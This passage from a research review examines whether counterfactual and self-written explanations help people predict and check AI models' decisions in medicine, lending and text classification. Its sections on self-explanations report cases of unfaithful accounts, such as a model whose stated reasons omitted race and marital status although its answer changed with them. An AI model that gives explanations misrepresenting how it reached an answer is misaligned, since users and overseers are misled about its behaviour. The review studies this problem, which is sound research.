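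### Comparing models with doctors

A change in wording may carry real medical information. Someone who describes pain in dramatic terms may be in more pain, so doctors might change their advice too. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,232 versions of cases and 7,356 judgments from ten physicians. No physician saw two versions of the same case, and the correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original version.

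On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful language cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points and a Qwen model's by 16. To exclude edits that changed the medical picture, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Averaged over four kinds of edit, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Llama 3.3 lost 3.5, Qwen lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 14.2. MedGemma, a medical model with the lowest accuracy on the original cases, lost only 1.3.

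The researchers had selected these cases for the physicians' stability, so it proves little that the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. The models' drop in accuracy is better evidence. A model that changed its answers at random would correct about as many errors as it introduced, leaving its accuracy roughly the same. A consistent drop means that the edits themselves made the models worse.

Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, extended the method to 100 synthetic emergency cases, varying the amount of clinical detail as well as the description of the patient. Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. The direction of the harm was different in the 2025 study, where the edits mostly led to less care. The two studies used different models and cases,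 and all the models tested are now old, so a hospital would need to audit the model it uses.

### Why an average can be sound when a single explanation is not

Suppose that a harmless rewording changes a model's advice towards urgent care in 5% of cases and away from it in another 5%. Adding the word "homeless" changes it towards urgent care in 8% of cases and away from it in 5%. One patient's advice changes to urgent care when a tester adds the word. Explaining this change by his homelessness would be wrong more often than right, because 5 of every 8 such changes might have happened with any rewording.

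Over 1,000 cases, the random changes in each direction cancel out and leave a net shift of 3 percentage points towards urgent care. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a result, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 + 0.05 - 0.03^2}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1 points. A shift of 3 points is therefore unlikely to be chance, even though nobody can identify the patients it affected.

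The edits in an audit also don't have to be the smallest possible or flip the decision, and the audit can still work if some are slightly off. But averaging doesn't remove side changes that always shift the result in the same direction, such as GPT-4o's typo corrections in the film reviews, so the audit should include harmless rewordings made by the same program.

### What American regulators ask for

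The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. Software that gives recommendations to clinicians does not count as a device if it meets four criteria, which the agency explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a clinician's judgment without replacing it. Clinicians must also be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

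A developer can still sell software that fails this criterion, but as a device under FDA oversight, so the criterion isn't a general duty to explain. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may find other ways to meet the criterion. The table compares the FDA's main recommendations with what a counterfactual provides.

| FDA recommendation | Does a counterfactual provide it? |
|---|---|
| State the purpose, the intended users and the patients covered | No |
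| List the information the software needs and how to obtain it | No |
| Describe in plain language how the software works, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies | No |
| Give relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected inputs | Partly |

A counterfactual alone would therefore be very unlikely to meet the criterion. It could help clinicians understand how the software applied its logic to this patient, which is one thing the FDA wants. A doctor who learns that the predicted risk depends heavily on "shortness of breath" can check whether the man really is breathless. But she also needs to know whether the model works for patients like him, and only clinical studies can show that. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on the reasoning that language models write out, cites London's similar argument that doctors often prescribe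 drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good trials show that the drugs work.

The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so adding a counterfactual wouldn't help the developer. The agency also warns that people rely more on automated suggestions when they have to act fast. If the hospital used the invented model to decide within minutes whether to move the man to intensive care, the software would be a device however good its explanations were.

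Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a patient needs a plain account of what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes the options. A counterfactual provides none of these directly, but it could help a patient challenge a recommendation. If a triage model told a woman to stay at home, and a counterfactual showed that it would have given her an appointment for the same symptoms without her typing errors, she would have good reason to ask a doctor to read her message.

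## Do explanations help people predict what the model will do?

Someone who understands why a model made one decision should be better at predicting its next one. For example, a loan officer who knows what lowers an applicant's chances with the bank's model should have some idea which letters it will reject. Researchers call this simulatability and measure it by asking people to predict a model's outputs.

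In a forward simulation test, people predict the model's output on a new input. The loan officer might study 16 old letters with the model's decisions, then predict its decision on a letter from a plumber. A counterfactual simulation test asks for a prediction on an edited version of an input people have already seen. The loan officer reads the hairdresser's letter, learns that the model rejected it, and predicts what the model would decide if the letter said she was a bookkeeper. In both tests, a prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong.

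### Why people must also predict without explanations

To find out whether explanations help people predict a model's decisions, researchers need to compare people who have seen the explanations with people who predict the same decisions without them. If loan officers who have read the explanations correctly predict 80% of the model's decisions, they might have done just as well without them. Most models are usually right, so people can score well by working out the correct answer themselves. When asked how an edit to the input will affect the decision, people can also score well by always predicting no change, because many edits have no effect.

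Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that no earlier study had isolated the effect of explanations in this way. They also blocked the two shortcuts. The model was right about half of the inputs and wrong about the other half, and half of the edits changed its output. In the forward test, people saw explanations only for the examples they studied, because an explanation of the test input can reveal the answer. Everyone had to answer every question, so a method couldn't score well by covering only the easy cases.

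### Being shown a counterfactual and being tested on one

Counterfactuals can appear in these experiments as explanations, test questions, or both. For example, the bank might explain a decision by showing the loan officer that the model approved a version of the letter with a clean payment record. A test question might ask her to predict the model's decision on a version with a different occupation. She could face that question after reading any kind of explanation, or none.

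Most recent studies use counterfactuals only as test questions. The explanations they evaluate are free text, usually a few sentences in which the model gives its reasons. These studies can show whether a model's stated reasons are useful, but not whether seeing an edited text that got a different decision helps people. Hase and Bansal's experiment did show people such edits.

### Five methods, two kinds of data

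Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 of their predictions about what two classifiers would output. One classifier labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

The students predicted the model's outputs without explanations, then predicted them again with explanations from one of five methods. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Without explanations, accuracy averaged 62.7% on text and 70.7% on the census records.

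| Method | What the students saw | Text | Census records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The five most influential words or facts, with scores | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | A rule, such as a word that makes the prediction very likely | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | A similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | A series of edits ending in a different prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +3.8 | +0.3 |

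On text, none of the changes was statistically significant. On the census records, only LIME's was.

Decision Boundary is the method that explains a prediction with a counterfactual. For a film review, it made 10,000 altered versions by swapping words for related ones, kept those that changed the classifier's label, and picked the one with the fewest changes. Students then saw the edits made one at a time, with the classifier's score after each, so they could see when the review crossed the boundary between positive and negative.

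One test item shows why this may not have helped. The classifier labelled this sentence positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Decision Boundary showed that replacing "bittersweet" with "sappy", "form" with "link" and "rich" with "unique" would make the label negative. The students then had to predict the label of a different edit, in which the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". The correct answer was negative. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 answers were right, and no method improved on the students' earlier accuracy.

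A student who knows that one edit works still has to judge whether another edit is similar in the way that affects the classifier's output. The loan officer would have the same difficulty. She might know that the model approves the hairdresser's letter with a clean payment record, but not what it would do if the missed payment were two years old.

This is weak evidence against counterfactual explanations, though. The 95% interval for Decision Boundary on text runs from about −15 to +11 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Many of the edits were also nonsense because the program didn't check whether its word swaps made sense. Edits written by a modern language model might be easier to learn from. But the design may have slightly favoured the explanations. The students saw everything twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gains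 could have come from practice.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did", on a scale from 1 to 7. For text, LIME got the highest average rating (4.8), and Decision Boundary and Anchor got the lowest (3.9). The ratings did not predict how useful an explanation was. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

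### What a model's reasons imply about its other answers

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to free-text explanations. Suppose a model is asked whether eagles can fly, and it answers "yes" with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has given the reader a false idea of how the model behaves.

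They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. For each explanation, language models wrote ten related questions. Three people then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. The main measure is precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions where the model gave the implied answer}}{\text{questions where the explanation implied an answer}}$$

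Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

The measure does detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But nobody predicted the answers without seeing an explanation, so we can't tell from this study how much the explanations helped. On yes-or-no questions, guessing would be right about half the time. Precision also excludes the questions for which an explanation implied no answer, more than 40% of those generated, so an explanation can score well by implying very little. To catch this, Chen and colleagues also measured how varied the remaining questions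 were, and found almost no correlation between variety and precision.

Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility either (0.01), so people's ratings of how sensible an explanation was did not indicate whether it would lead them to the right predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports a similar result for fluency, with a language model making the predictions. Having another model rewrite explanations in smoother prose did not necessarily make them more useful, and the information in them seemed to matter more. Both results support Jacovi and Goldberg's view that an explanation's appeal to people does not show whether it is faithful.

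### More confidence, but little more accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, took their questions from the same collection as Chen and colleagues and added a comparison missing from that earlier work, between predictions made with and without explanations. They recruited 28 volunteers, all university students and most frequent users of language models. In the first phase, the volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an edited version of the question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

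There were seven kinds of edited question. Three language models wrote one kind each, and the other four kinds made specific changes, such as altering a condition. For example, one original question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the edited version supposed that the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of pins. The table shows how often the volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer correctly, based on 100 questions of each kind.

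| Edited question | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Condition altered | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Supporting fact added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Word like "all" or "some" changed | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2 |

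With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately confident" and 5 means "very confident". They were still wrong about more than a third of the questions.

Hong and Roth read these results favourably. They write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models, and in their conclusion they list the rise in confidence alongside the gains in accuracy. The figures for people don't support "consistently", since accuracy fell for one kind of question and stayed the same for another. The overall gain of 2 points is also small enough to be chance. If the explanations changed one prediction in ten, random variation would typically move the accuracy over 700 questions by about 1.2 points. In their results section, Hong and Roth more cautiously call the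 improvements "modest and uneven".

The explanations made people feel that they understood GPT-4 much better, but people could predict its answers only slightly better, if at all. This rise in confidence is harder to see as a benefit than any gain in accuracy, because confidence is useful if people feel surer when they are more likely to be right.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest that they tended to do well when the edited question depended on something the explanation had stated. When the edit changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover, they had no basis for a prediction. Sometimes a detail misled them. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one volunteer concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a detail that sounds persuasive but doesn't determine the model's answer.

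### Language models as the predictors

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models make the predictions instead. When Hong and Roth did this, the explanations seemed to help far more than they had with people. Accuracy rose by about 15 points with GPT-4.1 and by about 31 with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Much of that gain came from how answers were scored. The models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. In one comparison, explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 62% to 81%, but they also raised the share of questions it answered from 75% to 91%. On the questions it did answer, accuracy rose only from 84% to 89%.

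The largest recent study is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether a model's reasons for one answer helped five other models, rather than people, predict the first model's answer to a similar question. The first model only had to give its reasons in ordinary prose. This was a less demanding task than in the 2025 study led by Mayne, where models often failed to find small edits that would change their own answers.

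Most of the 7,000 pairs of questions were written from tables of real records. A typical pair describes two patients who differ in one or two facts and asks whether each has heart disease. Other pairs concern diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees who might leave, and bank customers. One set instead presents dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

Mayne and colleagues measured the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), where $A$ is the predictors' accuracy:

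$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, the error rate falls from 30% to 20%. The explanations have removed a third of the errors, so the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. An improvement from 90% to 93.3% would have the same NSG.

Explanations from all 18 models helped with prediction. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest model, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, had the lowest gain, but size made no consistent difference among the larger models. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users helped more than the models' own reasoning traces, which were over five times as long.

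These averages combine very different results across tasks. The NSG was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the self-driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, one Gemma model had an NSG of −30%, which means its explanations made predictions worse.

### How often the explanations misled

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. The rates they published for ten models ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. GPT-5.2's rate was 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.4%. These rates may overstate the harm explanations did, because they include questions the predictors would have got wrong without the explanations.

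Some cases are clear, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female executive who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation gave her occupation as the dominant factor and mentioned neither her race nor her marital status. All five predictors expected the same answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, but Sonnet's answer changed. Race and marital status were changed together, so it isn't clear whether one or both affected the answer, but a lender's compliance officer would want to know about either.

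This case wasn't typical of the income questions. Misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant facts, and aren't generally hiding social bias. That fits their income data, but Matton and colleagues found hidden social influences using questions designed to reveal them.

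### Did the models know something about themselves?

Explanations might help with prediction just by giving ordinary reasons for an answer, regardless of which model wrote them. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's |
|---|---|---|
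| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped more than explanations borrowed from other models. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit didn't depend on a model describing itself.

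The remaining difference is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. The other model was explaining its own answer rather than the first model's, and may have reached it for different reasons. It also had no record of the first model's behaviour to learn from. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same records of one model's behaviour, they found that the model predicting itself had no advantage.

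### Can models stand in for people?

Testing explanations on models instead of people assumes that the same explanations help both. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* bases this assumption on earlier work, which found that people tend to give better ratings to explanations that help a model predict. But in Hase and Bansal's experiment, people's ratings didn't reflect how well they could predict what the model would do.

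Agreement between people and models depends on the task. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied nearly as often as people agreed with each other. When the task was to predict another model's answer, Hong and Roth's language models made the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would match about half the time.

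Models may also make different mistakes from people. Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues' predictors wrongly expected the answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced the range to between 12% and 20%, so part of the gain came from correcting this error. Hong and Roth's volunteers often did the opposite and assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer to a similar question. An explanation that corrects a predictor's tendency to expect too many changes might not help someone who already expects no change.

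*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models making predictions can bypass the explanations. For instance, two models that learned from similar text may give similar answers, so one could predict the other by answering the question itself. Stronger predictors may also have less to gain from explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two strongest gained about 5 points each, and the other three gained 11 or 12.

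The type of input may matter as much as who is predicting. By the same formula, Hong and Roth's volunteers had an NSG of about 5%. For Hase and Bansal's students, it was between −5% and 10% on film reviews, depending on the method, but 38% with LIME on census records. Mayne and colleagues' models show a similar pattern. Mayne and colleagues took nearly all of their main data from tables, but on a set of handwritten questions about social stereotypes, the NSG was 9% for a Qwen model and 3% for a Gemma model.

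Tables may be easier because a person who reads that income was decisive can see at once whether the next record has a different income. In text, the reader also has to judge whether the model treats "teary" the same way as "sappy". The self-driving dilemmas also gave low results, so the stereotype questions may have been difficult for another reason. Even so, the text tasks are more like the hairdresser's letter or a hospital note than the tables are, and their results give much less reason to expect that an explanation will help people predict the model's next decision.

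## Do people decide better when they are shown counterfactual explanations?

A loan officer needs to make the right decision about the letter in front of her, not predict the model's next decision. An explanation might help her decide even if it teaches her little about the model in general.

Researchers have measured four outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether applicants use it to choose a change they can actually make, whether loan officers follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong (called "appropriate reliance"), and whether the officers' decisions are correct more often.

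One outcome can improve without the others. Suppose the model is right about 90% of letters and the officer is right about 80% when she works alone. If explanations lead her to follow the model every time, her accuracy rises to 90%, but she also repeats all of the model's mistakes.

### What satisfaction ratings measure

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) wrote 30 scenarios in which a person could get a better outcome by changing something, and 206 people rated them online, mostly on a scale from 1 to 6. The scenarios came from programs that explain decisions about tables of data, such as income records. The researchers made some scenarios worse on purpose, for example by recommending a change to a person's age.

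People rated their satisfaction with the explanations at 3.0 on average, with individual scenarios ranging from 1.4 to 5.2. They rated how understandable the wording was at 4.8 on average, so they understood many explanations that didn't satisfy them.

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) later analysed the same ratings in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* and found that feasibility and trust predicted satisfaction best. The result for trust is less informative than it sounds, because the two statements people rated were so similar that anyone who agrees with one will usually agree with the other. The statement for satisfaction was "This scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", and the one for trust was "I believe that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome". The remaining qualities,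 such as fairness and completeness, still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. But nearly all the ratings rose and fell together, probably because people judged each explanation as a whole.

A high rating therefore shows that people find the advice practical and expect it to work, but not that it would work. In the earlier example, the hairdresser would probably have given a high rating to the advice to make every payment on her van, but the points model still rejected her letter when it said she had done so.

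Professionals' ratings of explanations also don't show whether the explanations improve decisions. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), which concerned patients who had briefly lost consciousness, reports that people found arguments built from importance scores more plausible and easier to understand than counterfactual ones. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) reports that expert underwriters preferred the explanations of a specially tuned language model to those of an untuned one.

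Brown and colleagues came a little closer to answering this question. They asked 39 nurses and doctors to rank the five facts that best indicated a patient was at high risk, and let them revise the ranking after each explanation. Every type of explanation influenced some rankings, but the new rankings may have been no better than the old ones.

### Which change would an applicant choose?

In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) tested whether people prefer plain counterfactuals, such as "your income would have to be $42,000", or explanations that also suggest an action. Fifty-four online workers played loan officers and ranked three explanations for each of 15 customers. They ranked the explanation with a specific action first in 49% of cases, the one with a general kind of action first in 26%, and the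 plain counterfactual first in 25%.

The preference depended on the advice. One customer, Evan, earned $30,000 and needed to earn $42,000. Many participants found it condescending to tell him to get a promotion or a second job. The plain counterfactuals were also padded to match the length of the others, which may have made participants like them less. And participants were choosing what to tell somebody else, so the study measured which explanations they liked rather than what an applicant would do.

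Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, instead asked people to imagine that a lender had refused them. Their invented applications contained five facts: income, credit score, employment, education and the amount requested. They compared plain distance, which treats all changes as equally hard, with a weighted version:

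$$d_w(x, x') = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is how hard the person finds it to change fact $i$. Suppose the hairdresser could get her loan either by asking for £15,000 instead of £20,000 or by raising her revenue from £38,000 to £45,000. If the range is £50,000 for loans and £100,000 for revenues, the unweighted distances are 0.10 and 0.07, so raising revenue counts as the smaller change. But if she finds revenue three times as hard to change as the loan amount, its distance becomes 0.21, and the smaller loan is the better suggestion.

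In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, 20 online workers each chose between two changes in 20 cases. They preferred the change that was closer by plain distance in 63.81% of cases. The study used only pairs on which plain distance disagreed with a weighted distance, whose weights the researchers had set themselves. People might have chosen the closer change more often on pairs where both measures agreed. The pilot shows more clearly that the weighted distance matched people's choices less often than plain distance did. One participant, for example, would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than asked for a smaller loan.

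The main study therefore used a statistical model to estimate each person's own weights. Its 41 participants each had two interviews of about an hour. In the first, they chose between two changes 25 times, and the model estimated their weights from these choices. In the second, they chose between changes in 15 new cases, and 80.2% of the time they picked the one that was closer according to their own weights. They also had firm limits. One person ruled out any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments, and another ruled out raises of more than 20%.

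Choudhury and colleagues combined the two findings into a rule that discards any change beyond a person's limits and then picks the closest by that person's weights. They report that it predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy, but that is 27 of only 32 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. They also built the rule from the same data, which they acknowledge may have inflated its accuracy. The 80.2% figure is better evidence because it covers 615 choices and the weights came from an earlier session.

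The practical lesson for lenders is to ask applicants what they can change, since even a carefully chosen general formula may fit them badly. But it is easy to say "I would earn more" in an interview. The study measured which action people would choose, not whether they could carry it out or whether it would get them a loan.

### Do counterfactuals help people catch mistakes?

People tend to accept an explanation that supports the model's answer. A counterfactual shows what would have led to a different answer, so it might make them more critical. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested this with ten students and seven therapists who had almost 13 years of experience on average.

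The participants watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and scored the movement. They then saw a model's score and could change their own. In one condition, the model's score came with a chart of the three most important measurements, such as the angle of the shoulder. In the other, participants also read how those measurements would need to change for the model to give a different score. The researchers chose eight cases for each condition so that the model was wrong in five.

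The table shows how the results changed when participants saw the counterfactuals as well as the chart.

| | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model scores accepted | 11 fewer of 35 | 28 fewer of 50 |
| Right model scores accepted | 6 fewer of 21 | 4 fewer of 30 |
| Correct decisions overall | 5 more of 56 | 24 more of 80 |

Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. By their counts, that is the drop in all wrong decisions (29 of 136), and the drop in accepted mistakes was larger. The share of wrong scores that the therapists accepted fell by 31%, but the share of correct scores they accepted also fell, by 29%. This looks more like general distrust than better judgment.

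This matters because few hospitals would use a model that is wrong in five cases out of eight. If these rates carried over to a model that is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, the therapists would catch about 3 more mistakes but reject about 26 more correct scores. The students would catch about 6 more mistakes but reject about 12 more correct scores. People might behave differently with a better model, and seven therapists are too few for a precise estimate, but the experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals would improve decisions in normal use.

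Participants gave the model a trust score of 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with the counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower score more accurate because the model was right in 37.5% of cases. For a good model, 45 would be too low. The counterfactuals also raised the average decision time from 57 seconds to 75.

In a study of lending, counterfactuals had the opposite effect on reliance. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 online participants approve or reject eight loan requests, presented as tables of facts. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations, but with them followed the model more often when it was right. Cau and Spano conclude in the abstract that counterfactuals increased overall accuracy, but call this a potential improvement in their list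 of contributions. The participants were not loan officers, so the result may not apply to experienced ones.

Timing may matter too. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which argue against the model's recommendation but are not counterfactual edits. Showing them only when a person's trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing them every time helped less. If counterfactuals work in a similar way, a bank might do better to show them selectively than with every decision.

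### A single value or a range

The hairdresser could be told either that revenue of £45,000 would have got her the loan, or that any revenue from £45,000 to £55,000 would have. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of counterfactual. In the study, 236 online workers, not professionals, estimated the prices of Dutch houses from tables of ten facts.

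Each participant saw no explanation, importance scores, counterfactuals with single values or counterfactuals with ranges. The counterfactuals showed what would have lowered the model's predicted price by €50,000. In the first part, participants saw the model's prediction and then gave their own estimate. On the researchers' transformed scale, errors were about 0.16 standard deviations smaller with ranges than with no explanation. They were 0.12 smaller with single values, which was not statistically significant, and 0.10 smaller with importance scores.

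Röber and colleagues' experiment shows only that ranges were better than no explanation. They call ranges clearly superior to the other explanations, but the differences between the explanations were not significant. The benefit of ranges also disappeared in the second part, where people had to estimate prices before seeing the model's prediction.

In the last part, people could give their own estimate or let the model decide. Those who had seen ranges chose the model more often than people who had seen no explanations, unless the researchers hid three of the ten facts. Choosing the model probably helped them, because people generally made larger errors on their own. But the researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether ranges help people notice when the model is wrong.

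### Trials with clinicians

Larger and newer trials with clinicians mostly use other kinds of explanation. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians used a deliberately biased model to diagnose acute respiratory failure. When they saw its predictions with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The biased predictions may have caused the whole fall, so the result is evidence that the explanations failed to protect clinicians from the bias, but not that they did harm.

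Explanations may add little when a model's predictions are good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap also marked the areas that had influenced the model. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The same review covers a study in which 118 non-experts said they understood and trusted counterfactual images more than two kinds of heatmap. These ratings do not measure whether the images improved diagnosis.

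Even a model's confidence score can mislead people. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases and found that high confidence scores increased trust but also overreliance, which reduced accuracy. Experience seems to offer some protection against overreliance. In a study of skin diagnosis by Xu and others, cited in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors were better at resisting it.

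### Decisions about text

Bansal, Wu and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on text in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They pointed out that earlier studies had used models much more accurate than the people they were helping, so explanations could raise people's accuracy just by making them follow the model. The model would have done better still on its own.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave short written arguments for the logic questions. None of the explanations were counterfactuals, although some highlighted the evidence for both possible answers.

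On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights of the text supporting that answer were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations to the confidence score didn't significantly improve people's accuracy in any of the study's three tasks. For reviews, highlights that one of the researchers chose by hand helped no more than those made by a program, so poor explanations can't be the only reason accuracy didn't improve.

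Explanations of the model's answer tended to help when the model was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions but slightly more accurate on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot.

### How much can any explanation add?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, worked out how to limit the possible benefit of an explanation before testing it. Let $x$ be the text, $s$ the true answer, $a$ the person's decision and $u(a, s)$ the value of that decision, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The two quantities that matter most are

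$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}[u(a, s)]$$

$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \, \mathbb{E}[u(a, s) \mid x]\Big]$$

$R_\varnothing$ is the best score someone can get without reading the text, knowing only how common each answer is. $R_X$ is the score of an ideal reader, who knows how likely each answer is for every possible text and always makes the best decision.

An ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation. The explanation depends only on the text and the model's prediction, and the prediction depends only on the text, so neither can contain information about the true answer that the text lacks. An explanation can therefore help only people who don't fully use the information in the text on their own, and it can't improve their decisions beyond $R_X$.

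Suppose 70 of every 100 loan applicants would repay. Someone who approves everybody is right 70% of the time. If an ideal reader of the applicants' letters would be right 85% of the time, reading the letters can raise accuracy by at most 15 points. If loan officers who see the model's recommendation already reach 80%, no explanation, counterfactual or otherwise, can add more than 5 points. Researchers can check this limit with little effort by having officers decide some old cases without explanations.

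In practice, the limit is an estimate. No two letters are the same, so each one would seem to predict its own outcome perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar texts, which may lose information that a careful reader would use. If a loan officer has met the applicant, the calculation also has to include what the officer knows that isn't in the letter.

They applied the method to the reviews from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and to an earlier study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The table shows the change in people's accuracy with explanations, in percentage points.

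| Reviews | Explanation | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, real or fake | Influential words highlighted | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Hotels, real or fake | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Hotels, real or fake | Random words highlighted | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Books, positive or negative | Evidence for the model's answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Beer, positive or negative | Evidence for the model's answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
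| Beer, positive or negative | Evidence for both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |

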